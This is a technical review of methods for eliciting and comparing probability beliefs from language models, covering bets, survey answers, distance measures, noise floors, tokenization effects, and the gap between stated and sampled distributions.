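**Bets** give inequalities. Someone who risks b to win w and cares only about the expected payoff accepts when p · w is at least (1 − p) · b, that is, when

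p ≥ b / (b + w)

Accepting the even bet implies a believed probability p of at least 0.5, and refusing to risk 4 to win 1 implies that p is below 0.8.

The bounds depend on the assumption about risk. If losses count twice as much as gains, b doubles in the formula and the same two decisions place the belief between 0.67 and 0.89. Mikkola and colleagues note that it is hard to choose payments that match an expert's attitude to risk, and that in principle one should elicit that attitude too.

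A single decision may also be partly random. For bets at stated odds, Smolin and Wilder replace the sharp threshold with a gradual one:

logit Pr(accept) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

where τ is the break-even probability b/(b + w). Take α = 0, β = 2 and a belief of 2/3. The model then accepts the even bet 80% of the time and the 4-to-1 bet 20% of the time. So in 4% of cases it would make both decisions the other way round, refusing the better bet and taking the worse one. Repeating each offer and varying the odds shows where acceptance passes 50%, which is a better estimate than two single decisions.

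**Likert answers**, such as "unlikely", "neutral" and "likely", have an order but no fixed numerical values. An ordered model adds cut-points cₖ between neighbouring answers:

logit Pr(answer k or lower) = cₖ − β · logit(z)

If the cut-points around "likely" correspond to beliefs of 0.6 and 0.85, that answer suggests a belief between them, though less precisely when β is small. Researchers don't know in advance where the cut-points lie for a given language model, so they have to estimate them from many cases in which it has also answered in other ways, as Smolin and Wilder do with a similar statistical model. In some of their prompts, Smolin and Wilder avoid the problem by offering numerical ranges as the options, so the answer is already an interval.

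### The five answers side by side

The table gives the probability of heads from each answer and the *total variation distance* between each pair. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities, so with two outcomes it is the difference between the two probabilities of heads. For the bets, the table shows the distance to the nearest belief between 0.5 and 0.8.

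| Answer | Probability of heads | From stated probability | From Beta(8,4) | From samples | From option probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.67 | – | | | |
| Stated Beta(8,4) | 0.667 | 0.003 | – | | |
| 41 heads in 50 samples | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.15 | – | |
| Option probabilities | 0.917 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | – |
| Two bets | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The two stated answers agree almost exactly, while the samples and the option probabilities lean further towards heads. The sampled frequency has a standard error of about 0.05, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why it differs from the stated probability by 0.15.

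The other distances are less informative than they look. The bets are consistent with both stated answers, but they would be consistent with any number between 0.5 and 0.8. The gap between the samples and the option probabilities could come from rescaling alone, because it would vanish if about two thirds of the answers that begin with some other word turned out to be heads.

### Choosing a distance

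Total variation is easy to interpret because it is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Meister and colleagues use it to compare models' answers with opinion surveys. They turn next-token probabilities, written series and stated distributions into shares of the same multiple-choice options, then average the distance from the survey over questions and groups. For comparison, their baseline of giving every option the same share has an average distance of 0.363 from the survey, and their baseline of 30 random draws from the survey's own distribution has an average distance of 0.115.

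Total variation does not account for how similar the outcomes are. A forecast that exactly 7 of the next ten tosses will land heads is at the maximum distance of 1 from both a forecast of exactly 8 and a forecast of exactly 2. Total variation is also the same, 0.01, for a change from 0.50 to 0.51 and a change from 0.989 to 0.999, though the second divides the probability of the unlikely outcome by eleven.

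*Kullback–Leibler divergence* picks up that second difference:

KL(p, q) = Σₖ pₖ · log(pₖ / qₖ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q measures how much worse, on average, a forecaster who uses q will score than one who uses p, when p is right and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The divergence for a change from 0.989 to 0.999 is about 80 times that for a change from 0.50 to 0.51. It also depends on which distribution comes first. With natural logarithms, it is 0.24 from 0.67 to 0.917 and 0.17 in the other direction. It is infinite if q gives zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under p. Like total variation, it ignores any ordering among the outcomes.

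*Wasserstein distance* is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. For outcomes on a line, it is the area between the two cumulative curves:

W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

The forecast of 7 heads is now 1 away from the forecast of 8 and 5 away from the forecast of 2. We usually want this for counts, prices or temperatures. But the distance depends on the unit of measurement, and it makes no sense for options like nationalities unless someone decides how far apart they are. It is also not very sensitive to rare events. Moving a probability of 0.001 by one step adds only 0.001 to the distance, even if the outcome was impossible before.

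*Energy distance* compares the typical gap between the two distributions with the typical gaps within each of them. In its squared form it is

E = 2 · E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from one distribution, Y and Y′ are independent draws from the other, and E|...| is an average. Researchers can estimate it from samples without sorting them into bins or fitting a curve, and it also works for several quantities at once. On a line it equals twice the area under the squared gap between the cumulative curves, so many small gaps count for less than they do in Wasserstein distance.

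Capstick and colleagues compare priors using an energy statistic that runs from 0 to 1. One common way to get that range is to divide E by 2 · E|X − Y|, but the result can fail to reflect how far apart two forecasts are. If each forecast is a single exact number, the score is 1 whenever the numbers differ, whether by one toss or a thousand.

| Measure | 0.67 and 0.82 | 0.67 and 0.917 | "Exactly 7" and "exactly 8" | "Exactly 7" and "exactly 2" |
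|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.06 | 0.24 | infinite | infinite |
| Wasserstein | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1 | 5 |
| Energy, squared form | 0.05 | 0.12 | 2 | 10 |

The choice of measure matters less for yes-or-no events, because total variation, Wasserstein and energy distance all depend only on the difference between the two probabilities and so rank gaps in the same order. Kullback–Leibler divergence can rank them differently, mostly near 0 and 1. Total variation seems the best default for unordered options, and Wasserstein distance for numerical quantities. Researchers should choose a measure before they see the results, because with four available they could easily find one that makes a gap look large or small.

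A distance can also show how well one distribution explains a whole set of stated probabilities. Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*, divide the possible outcomes into n categories and ask an expert for the probability of each. They treat the answers as noisy data, scattered around the predictions of some prior, and search for the prior that fits best. A number α measures the fit, with higher values meaning less scatter:

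α ≈ (n − 1) / (2 · KL)

where KL is the divergence of the expert's answers from the fitted predictions. Suppose a model gives 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45 as the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 heads in two tosses. Beta(8,4) predicts 0.13, 0.41 and 0.46. The divergence is 0.02, so α is about 50, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.07 in the middle category. Whether that is a good fit depends on the noise floor.

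### Calibrating words against a known answer

All the rules so far change the format of a model's outputs but otherwise take them at face value. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, July 2026) proposes treating a model's words as an indirect observation of the *reference posterior*, the correct distribution over the possible states given the evidence. This reference comes from a separate statistical model and doesn't depend on the language model or the wording of the prompt.

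The researcher first fixes a *semantic map*, a list of which phrases express which state, in advance. In Dixon's medical example, "urgent review" has probability 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15 under one wording of the prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under another. The most likely phrase changes, but both phrases mean that the patient is urgent, and their total is 0.60 both times. Phrases that express none of the listed states go into a separate category. The researcher then rescales the rest, as with "heads" and "tails".

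What comes next is new. The researcher takes many cases with a known reference posterior and fits a formula that turns the rescaled probabilities into that posterior. With two states it has the form

logit(π) = a + b · logit(p)

where p is the rescaled probability and π the estimate of the reference posterior. For our coin, p is 0.917, or odds of 11 to 1, while the correct odds are 2 to 1. A formula with a = 0 and b = 0.29 would turn one into the other. A single case can't show that these are the right values, of course, so Dixon fits the formula on one set of cases and tests it on others.

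In the main experiment, Dixon tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and one that the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini, on simulated cases with three states and exactly known posteriors. For each model, Dixon fitted the formula to 240 cases and tested it on 100 held-out cases. Before calibration, the spread of the word probabilities had no correlation with the spread of the correct posterior, so it did not indicate how uncertain a case was. After calibration, the correlation was 0.74.

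The average remaining error was just under 0.04 for both models. Dixon measures it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of two distributions from their midpoint and is always finite. For a coin, 0.04 is roughly the divergence between a 0.67 chance of heads and a 0.87 or 0.90 chance, depending on the logarithm's base. The recovery is therefore fairly loose, though a few bad cases may account for much of the average. Repeating the measurements wouldn't reduce the error much, because less than 2% of the squared error (on a log-ratio scale) came from variation between repetitions.

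Dixon also compared the phrase probabilities, before calibration, with probabilities that the same model printed as numbers. On 200 short market commentaries with hand-checked reference answers, the phrase probabilities gave the right one of four states 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the printed probabilities. This is one task in one field, and Dixon doesn't claim that phrase probabilities will always do better.

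The calibrated estimates were mostly stable when the wording changed. After paraphrasing, they stayed within a preset margin in 94% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. Moving the evidence ahead of the definitions lowered those figures to 71% and 81%, although the information was the same. When Dixon replaced a piece of evidence with a contradictory one, the estimates moved in the right direction at least 95% of the time.

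The simulated experiment avoided one of the main difficulties by restricting the models to three short codes. Those codes together received more than 99.9999% of the probability, so there was almost nothing to rescale. With free text, the listed states can receive much less of the probability, and rescaling can then magnify errors. Dixon proves that if the errors in grouping and scoring the phrases add up to at most e, and the listed states receive at least m of the probability, the rescaled probabilities are off by at most 2e/m in total. An error of 0.03 can grow to 0.075 when m is 0.8, and to 0.30 when m is 0.2.

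A more basic problem is that calibration can remove the belief we want to measure. Suppose a model is overconfident about every coin, and bets, states probabilities and answers accordingly. A formula fitted to the correct posteriors would correct the overconfidence and return the correct 2/3 even when the model believes 0.9. That is useful to a doctor who wants the right probability, but it is a failed elicitation by the standard of Garthwaite and colleagues. Dixon says explicitly that the method estimates an observable quantity for a particular application, not an internal belief. To learn about the belief, a researcher would have to fit the formula to the model's other answers instead of the correct posteriors.

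## How much disagreement can the conversion create?

After conversion, the five answers about the coin differed by up to 0.25. Some of that difference may come from the conversion rather than the model. The conversion can also hide real disagreement, because it discards information that would have distinguished two beliefs. Researchers can roughly estimate most of these errors and can often correct them with a few more prompts.

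### Different beliefs, same prediction

Beta(8,4), Beta(2,1) and certainty that r is 2/3 are different beliefs about the coin's bias r, but all three give heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. If three prompts each yielded a different one of these beliefs, the distance between the converted answers would be zero.

Collecting more next-toss predictions won't help, because infinitely many distributions of r have the same average. Statisticians call this problem *non-identifiability*. A prediction about two tosses together contains more, because the probability of two heads is the average of r², and

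average of r² = (average of r)² + variance of r

Two heads in a row become more likely as the belief about the bias becomes more uncertain. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme case, which is the last row here.

| Belief about the bias | Heads on next toss | Two heads in a row | Ten heads in a row | Heads again after one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
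| Certainly 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.017 | 0.667 |
| Beta(8,4) | 0.667 | 0.462 | 0.055 | 0.692 |
| Beta(2,1) | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.750 |
| Always heads (2/3) or always tails (1/3) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1 |

The remedy is to ask for *joint predictions*, meaning probabilities for several outcomes together. Wen and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the divergence between joint predictions approaches the divergence between the posteriors as the number of outcomes grows. Using joint rather than individual predictions can also matter for decisions. In one of their examples, a system recommends two films to a user of unknown taste. If it picks the two with the best individual chances, the user has a more than 10% chance of liking neither, whereas considering the films jointly lets it pick a pair of which the user will almost certainly like one.

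Two tosses are often too few in practice. A researcher would need about 3,400 pairs of tosses to distinguish 0.462 from 0.444 by sampling, at two standard errors, but only about 150 runs of ten tosses to distinguish 0.055 from 0.017. The tosses in each pair or run must also come from the same context. If the researcher samples single tosses in fresh contexts and pairs them afterwards, the two tosses in each pair are independent, and both will be heads 44% of the time whatever the model believes about the bias.

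The researcher could instead ask how likely the second flip is to land heads if the first one does. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) points out that any joint prediction for two outcomes determines this conditional prediction through Bayes' rule.

People who train neural networks have run into the same problem. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) trains networks to predict two outcomes for the same input, which separates a network's ignorance from real randomness. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) measures ignorance by the predicted correlation between the two outcomes, and shows that training on single outcomes can't provide this measure without further assumptions.

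### Assumptions about structure

Joint predictions depend more heavily on the likelihood that the researcher supplies. If tosses are independent, Beta(8,4) gives two heads a probability of 0.46. If the model instead treats 30% of tosses as copies of the previous result, the same Beta(8,4) gives 0.52.

Probabilities of rare events are even more sensitive to the choice of distribution. Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's temperature with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 5. Under a normal distribution, the chance of more than 40 degrees is about 0.00003. Under a heavier-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, it is about 0.003 with the same mean and standard deviation. The model's forecast doesn't specify which distribution to use, so a hundredfold disagreement with its other answers could come entirely from the researcher's choice.

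The researcher can convert the parameters under two or three plausible likelihoods and report the range, or ask the model directly for a few of the predictions and see which likelihood fits them. When the researcher controls the problem, stating the likelihood in the prompt is better. Filbry and colleagues do this in their protein task by giving the model the exact distributions that generate the measurements.

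### Chance and the noise floor

Take a model that answers "heads" 70% of the time. Run the prompt 50 times, then another 50 times, and the two shares of heads will differ by 0.07 on average. For two outcomes and two batches of n answers, the expected difference is about

2 · √(p(1 − p) / (πn))

The difference will exceed 0.18 in about one case in twenty. Disagreement grows with the number of options. With ten equally likely options and 50 answers per batch, the expected total variation distance is 0.24.

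Averaging the distance over many questions doesn't remove this, because distances are never negative and so chance errors in opposite directions can't cancel. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared programs that run the same model, averaging repeated readings of the probabilities before computing the distance. Even next-token probabilities varied between identical queries, partly because of other requests the computer was processing at the time. For one pair of programs, which were in fact running the same code, the estimated distance kept falling with more repetitions until it reached the distance between a program and a copy of itself. For another pair, it levelled off at a higher value, which indicates a real difference.

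To estimate the noise floor, the researcher runs each elicitation twice, with as many answers each time as in the main comparison, and measures the distance between the repeats. Splitting a batch of 50 in half instead would give a floor about 1.4 times as high, because each half has only 25 answers. If the answers are sampled, the researcher can also test the distance between the two elicitations without extra runs. The researcher pools the answers from both, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes the distance between the groups, repeating this a thousand times. If the actual distance is larger than 95% of the reshuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation for it.

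Subtracting the floor from the measured distance overcorrects, because chance inflates small gaps a lot and large ones hardly at all. If the true gap is 0.15 and each batch has 50 answers, the measured gap averages about 0.155, not 0.22. In the results of Meister and colleagues, the floor for series of 30 answers was 0.115. The best series, from GPT-4, was 0.278 away from the opinion surveys, so chance explains little of that distance.

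Repeating the same questions measures only part of the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates *prediction noise*, the variation between runs of the same question, from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. More runs reduce prediction noise, but only more questions reduce data noise. A researcher who finds an average gap of 0.15 on 20 questions needs to account for both kinds of noise to say whether the gap would hold for similar questions. Rewording the prompts adds another kind of variation, which exact repeats can't detect.

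### Zeros

To keep zeros from making the Kullback–Leibler divergence infinite, researchers *clip* the probabilities, replacing any value below some small number c with c. If the reference gives an outcome a probability of 0.1 and the model gives it zero, that outcome adds

0.1 · ln(0.1 / c)

to the divergence. With c = 0.000001 this is 1.15 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With c = 0.001 it is 0.46.

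Filbry and colleagues clip probabilities at 0.000001. In one case they told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to work out a difficult posterior without running simulations, and it gave two of the four protein classes zero probability. The correct probabilities were 0.162 and 0.261. The divergence is 4.9 nats with their clipping value, but would be 2.0 with c = 0.001. The total variation distance is about 0.42 either way. Filbry and colleagues have a good reason to penalise zeros heavily, because a Bayesian who gives a hypothesis zero probability can never raise that probability, whatever the evidence.

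That reason applies only if the model's probability is exactly zero. A written "0.000" may be rounded. An answer that never appears in 50 runs could still have a probability of nearly 6%, because an answer with that probability would be absent from about one in twenty batches of 50. Dixon calls an option "unknown, not impossible" when an interface returns only the twenty most probable tokens and the option isn't among them.

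*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) fills such gaps by dividing the leftover probability equally among the missing options, but gives none of them more than the least likely option that appeared. A missing option can't be more probable than the twentieth token, which sets a tighter limit. The safest approach is to run the comparison with the missing option at zero and again at that limit. If the conclusion is the same both times, it doesn't depend on the missing value. For all other zeros, researchers should report the clipping value and a distance that doesn't depend on it, such as total variation.

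### Spellings, letters and digits

Option probabilities have their own errors because models assign probabilities to tokens, and most models treat "D" and " D" with a leading space as different tokens. *Mind the Gap* (2025) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions that ended in "Answer:" and varied only whether the following space belonged to the prompt or to the answer token. Accuracy changed by as much as 11%, and the top-ranked model changed too. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 7.4 to 1.7 percentage points when the space was part of the answer token, as the paper recommends. Researchers can also add the probabilities of "D" and " D" together.

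Adding up spellings doesn't help when the reply starts with some other word. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) notes that a reply may open with a phrase such as "My answer is", and tests a method that restricts the model to the listed options. The method gives every option a probability, but it amounts to the same rescaling as before and doesn't show what would have followed "My". *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) defines confidence both before and after rescaling, and warns that neither version gives the probability of the final answer if the model reasons in writing first. To measure that probability, the researcher has to sample complete answers.

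The letters assigned to the answer options can change the result even when every reply is in the right format. Lin (2026) had 11 open models fill in an eight-item depression questionnaire for people in 189 recorded interviews, in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*. In one version, A meant "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day", and another version reversed the order. The reversal changed the share of people whose scores passed the screening threshold by a median of 21 percentage points, and by up to 85.

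The remedy is to ask the question in both orders and average the results, preferably as log-odds. Suppose a model believes the odds of heads are 2 to 1, and a preference for the letter A doubles the odds of whatever A stands for. When A means heads, the odds of heads become 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. When A means tails, they become even, a probability of 0.5. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.65, slightly below the model's belief of about 0.67, while averaging the log-odds recovers the 2 to 1 odds exactly. The gap of 0.3 between the two orders shows how much a single order could mislead.

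Numbers raise a further problem, since models divide them into tokens differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. Suppose a model that writes single digits has to state a percentage, and "7" has probability 0.6 as the first token. After "7", it stops with probability 0.05, writes "0" with probability 0.5 and writes "5" with probability 0.4. If it always stops after two digits, the answers have these probabilities:

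- 7%: 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03
- 70%: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- 75%: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

A researcher who looked only at the first token would give 7% a probability of 0.6. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), which studies the numbers models pick, avoids this by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a number and then the probability of stopping. It also adds the probabilities of the forms with and without a leading space. The result has no sampling error, though it may miss a little probability on unusual spellings, such as "1" followed by "7" in a model that has a token for "17". Leaving out the stopping probability doesn't always matter much. Lin found that the study's code had included the stopping probability for only some of the numbers, and a check on 25 people showed that this had changed their expected scores by at most 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 24.

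### Missing answers

Suppose a researcher asks the coin question 100 times and gets 60 heads, 20 tails and 20 replies like "It's impossible to know". Discarding those 20 replies gives heads a share of 0.75. If all 20 had been heads, the share would have been 0.80, and if all had been tails, 0.60. In general, discarding a fraction f of the replies changes the share of any outcome by at most f.

Often f is tiny. In a guessing game, Filbry and colleagues replaced unreadable answers with an even split between yes and no, but they had to do this less than once in a thousand times. Failures can be concentrated in a few models, though. Among the 105 models in *The One-Word Census* (2026), the median failure rate was 0%, but four models failed more than 5% of the time, with DeepSeek R1 highest at 7.8%. A comparison between DeepSeek R1 and a typical model could therefore be off by almost 0.08 from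 failures alone.

Excluding poorly measured cases can also bias the results. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) excludes cases in which valid answers among the top five tokens account for less than 0.90 of the probability. This avoids inventing numbers, but cases in which a model spreads its probability over many answers are more likely to be excluded, so the remaining cases will make models look more decided than they are. Reporting the range of possible results, as with the coin, avoids this bias.

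### Same ranking, different level

Rank correlation doesn't measure differences in level. If one readout is 0.2 higher than another in every case, their rank correlation is still 1.

Lin compares two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, that rank people about equally well but flag very different numbers of them. Their AUCs were 0.81 and 0.80. The *AUC*, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Qwen would flag 24 people in 100 and Mistral 80, while 30 had passed the threshold on their own questionnaires. Two readouts of a single model could differ in the same way, which is why Smolin and Wilder score their predictions both by ranking and by R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain.

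For yes-or-no decisions by two raters A and B, Lin splits the rate of disagreement into two parts:

P(A ≠ B) = |P(A yes) − P(B yes)| + 2 · min[P(A yes, B no), P(A no, B yes)]

The first term is the disagreement that must occur when two raters say "yes" at different rates. Each of Lin's raters was a combination of a model, a prompt and a scoring rule. Two randomly chosen raters, each with an AUC of at least 0.70, disagreed on 40% of people, and unequal rates of "yes" accounted for 38 of the 40 percentage points.

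When one rater flags nearly everyone, the other can flag few people the first missed, even if the two rank people differently. When Lin then had each rater select the same number of people, taking those with the highest scores, disagreement between accurate raters was still about 18%. Researchers comparing two readouts should therefore report the average difference, with its sign, and a measure of how well their rankings agree.

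### What a report of disagreement should state

Lin recommends treating any change of model, numerical precision, software or wording as a new instrument, and Dixon archives model versions, observation times and probabilities before and after rescaling. Together with the errors above, this suggests that a report should give:

- the event, the set of outcomes, and whether the predictions are single or joint
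- the exact prompts, including the order and labels of the options
- the model version, date, software, temperature and other sampling settings
- every conversion rule, including the likelihood, smoothing constant, clipping value and list of phrases counted as each outcome
- the number of runs and the share of answers discarded or filled in, separately for each elicitation
- for option probabilities, the total on the listed options before rescaling, and how many tokens the interface returned
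- the distance next to its noise floor, and whether that floor covers repeated runs, the choice of questions or both
- the average signed difference and a rank correlation, if there are many cases
- how much the result changes under another reasonable likelihood, clipping value or option order

In the coin example, the model's stated probability of heads on the next toss was 0.67, but it answered "heads" in 41 of 50 runs, or 0.82, with no runs discarded. The gap is 0.15, while chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.05 if the model really answered "heads" 67% of the time. The researcher used only one wording of the question, which might have caused the gap.

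## Do the probabilities a model states match those it produces?

Experiments have found much larger gaps than the 0.15 in the coin example. When Jang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it chose A in all 200 runs. When they asked it to write out the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%. In tests like this, the stated distribution is usually more accurate. That alone does not show that the model believes the stated distribution, or that it has two conflicting beliefs.

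### The first comparisons

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested models' knowledge of English both by asking them questions and by directly reading the probabilities they assign to text. The two methods gave different results.

Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, applied the same idea to chance events. They tested base and post-trained versions of open models. They got a *stated answer* by asking a multiple-choice question, such as how likely a fair die is to land on 2. They got what they call a *revealed belief* by describing the die, ending the text with "The die lands on face", and reading the next-token probabilities of the possible numbers.

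For a single fair die, the larger models almost always chose the right probability when asked for it, but their next-token probabilities favoured the first face. They favoured the first option even more when the options were abstract and called A, B, C and D. Llama 3 70B gave "Left" a higher probability than "Right" even though the text described them as equally likely. Mentioning an earlier roll also shifted the probabilities strongly towards or away from its result, although the text described the two rolls as independent.

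The stated answers did worse when the text gave partial information about the result. When it said that the number was even and greater than 2, ten of eleven models chose a wrong stated probability at least 95% of the time. For nine of the eleven, the next-token probability of every face was within 0.17 of the correct value. These scores aren't directly comparable, because a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, while a distribution can be slightly off. But they show that neither readout is always better.

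Meister and colleagues, who introduced the term *knowledge-to-simulation gap*, told models the bias of a coin and asked for a flip. The option probabilities were far from the bias in the prompt, while the stated probabilities and written series of 30 flips were close to it. On opinion surveys, the stated distributions had an average total variation distance of 0.23 to 0.29 from the real answers, depending on the model. The distance for the option probabilities was 0.46 to 0.55, worse than giving every option the same share (0.36). People who guessed the distributions for two of the three sets of questions were off by 0.25.

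Rescaling the probabilities can correct some of this error. Applying a temperature to GPT-4's option probabilities reduced the distance between them and the surveys from 0.55 to 0.27. Temperature can't change the order of the options, so GPT-4 must have ranked them fairly well but put too much probability on the top one. For Llama 3 70B, rescaling only reduced the distance from 0.50 to 0.47.

### A 70/30 split that comes out as 100/0

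Jang and colleagues ran each of their prompts 200 times in fresh contexts at temperature 1. When they swapped the percentages in the 70/30 prompt, GPT-4o switched from always answering A to always answering B, so it had evidently used the instruction, but only to choose a single answer. Another prompt asked for 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o avoided 2, 3 and 4 but answered 1 every time.

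The 70/30 instruction concentrated even more probability on the top answer, raising its odds from about 670 to 1 with no percentages in the prompt to over two million to one.

They then tried ten prompts on each of five target distributions. Eight prompts asked for one random answer at a time, with various kinds of help, such as a report of the model's own bias or twenty sample answers in the right proportions. The average distance from the targets stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. A model that always gave a single most likely answer would score 0.54, so the help made little difference.

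The other two prompts asked for a whole distribution in one reply, either as a list of 20 draws or as probabilities, and both had an average distance of 0.03. For the probabilities prompt, the researchers drew 200 random answers from the probabilities GPT-4o wrote and compared those answers with the target. With that sampling, even perfectly stated probabilities would have differed from the target by about 0.04 on average, so GPT-4o's stated probabilities were as accurate as the test could show.

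One of the eight unsuccessful prompts failed because GPT-4o didn't pick numbers randomly. The prompt told it to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and then look up which option that number stood for. With a 70/30 split, numbers below 0.7 stood for A. The model applied the rule correctly every time, but all its "random" numbers were between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of runs, and when told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52%.

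The lists of 20 behave like stated distributions, even though they look like samples. GPT-4o wrote nearly the same sequence each time, and for a fair coin it mostly alternated heads and tails. When the researchers asked for a list with only one entry, the distance from the target rose back to between 0.30 and 0.60. A model seems to get the proportions right by arranging the entries, which it can only do when they are in the same list.

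The table compares five other models with GPT-4o. The averages cover the same five targets. The second column comes from a separate run.

| Model | Share of the top answer when asked for 70/30 | Average distance, one answer at a time | Average distance, lists of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
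| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.47 | below 0.01 |

GPT-5.4 was better at sampling than the other models. When asked for a random integer, it gave 59 of the 100 possible values, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 all 200 times. But GPT-5.4's samples were still far from several of the targets.

### The effect of post-training

Post-training probably accounts for much of this. Jang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. After post-training, the average distance from the targets rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. The one exception among the individual targets was a 70/30 split, which post-trained Llama sampled almost perfectly. The base models weren't good samplers either, and all three missed both uneven five-option targets by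 at least 0.30.

A weakness of this comparison is that the two kinds of model got different prompts. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave them three worked examples before the question, while the post-trained models got only the question, in chat format. Two further experiments largely remove this doubt.

OLMo 2 is an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The last three versions all received the question in chat format, so a change in prompt format can't explain the rise from 0.321 to 0.442.

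In the other experiment, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and changed only the parameters. They scaled the difference between the base and post-trained parameters and added it to the base model's parameters. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.459 with all of it, and 0.519 with 125% of it.

Longer training alone doesn't have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on trillions more tokens of ordinary text and code than its base model, without instruction training, and scored slightly better (0.168). Mondal and colleagues also found that base models' next-token probabilities were at least as accurate as those of post-trained models. Jang and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation, which they don't test: rewarding one answer at a time makes it optimal to repeat the best one.

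Post-training didn't make the written lists worse. For Llama 3.1, their distance from the targets ranged from 0.01 to 0.17 before post-training and from 0.02 to 0.10 after it. Post-training seems to have changed the report function for single answers but left intact whatever the model used to write the lists.

### Surveys and games

Survey questions require the model to supply the distribution, which the prompt contained in the tests with artificial targets. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and wrote descriptions of 100 Americans, covering race, sex, age, education, income and party. GPT-4o answered each question once as each person. The pooled answers were 0.46 away from the real ones on average, compared with 0.22 when the model was asked for the distribution of answers in a single request. Using the characteristics of each question's actual respondents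 didn't help.

Those figures compare each readout with the public, and two readouts can be equally far from the public without being close to each other. For two small Qwen models, the researchers also measured the distance between the pooled answers and the model's own stated distribution. It was 0.51 for one model and 0.56 for the other. When they varied the order of the options, the phrasing and the position of the personal description from call to call, the distances fell to 0.29 and 0.38. The pooled answers were then closer to the stated distribution than to an even split. So the single answers seem to contain some of the same information as the stated distribution, though most of it doesn't show when the prompt is fixed.

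A single belief could produce both a sharp distribution and a flat one. Different top answers are harder to explain, because a distortion that keeps the options in order can't change which one is most likely. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared the probabilities models stated with those they assigned to the answer options, using World Values Survey questions and three open models: Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo 3.1 32B. When the prompt asked about a particular country, the two readouts had different top answers on 37% of questions. Neither was consistently better at predicting the country's most common answer.

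They also measured entropy, scaled so that 0 means all the probability is on one option and 1 means an even split. Across six models and three other sets of survey questions, the average was 0.32 for option probabilities, 0.85 for stated distributions and 0.75 for people. So the stated distributions are also inaccurate, because they are too even. This can make a model look better informed than it is. OLMo's stated distributions matched Mongolians' answers better than those from all but one of 66 countries and regions, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. The match was close because Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly.

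The 37% overstates the conflict if the two prompts lead the model to answer different questions. With one prompt, the model has to simulate a single answer from "a typical respondent from Mongolia", and with the other it has to give the distribution of answers. Suppose a model believes that 40% of a country agrees with a claim, 25% is neutral and 35% disagrees. "Agree" is the most common answer, but the median respondent is neutral, so the model could reasonably choose "neutral" as typical. Near-ties can also inflate the figure, because the top two options in a flat distribution may be only a point or two apart, and a small error can swap them.

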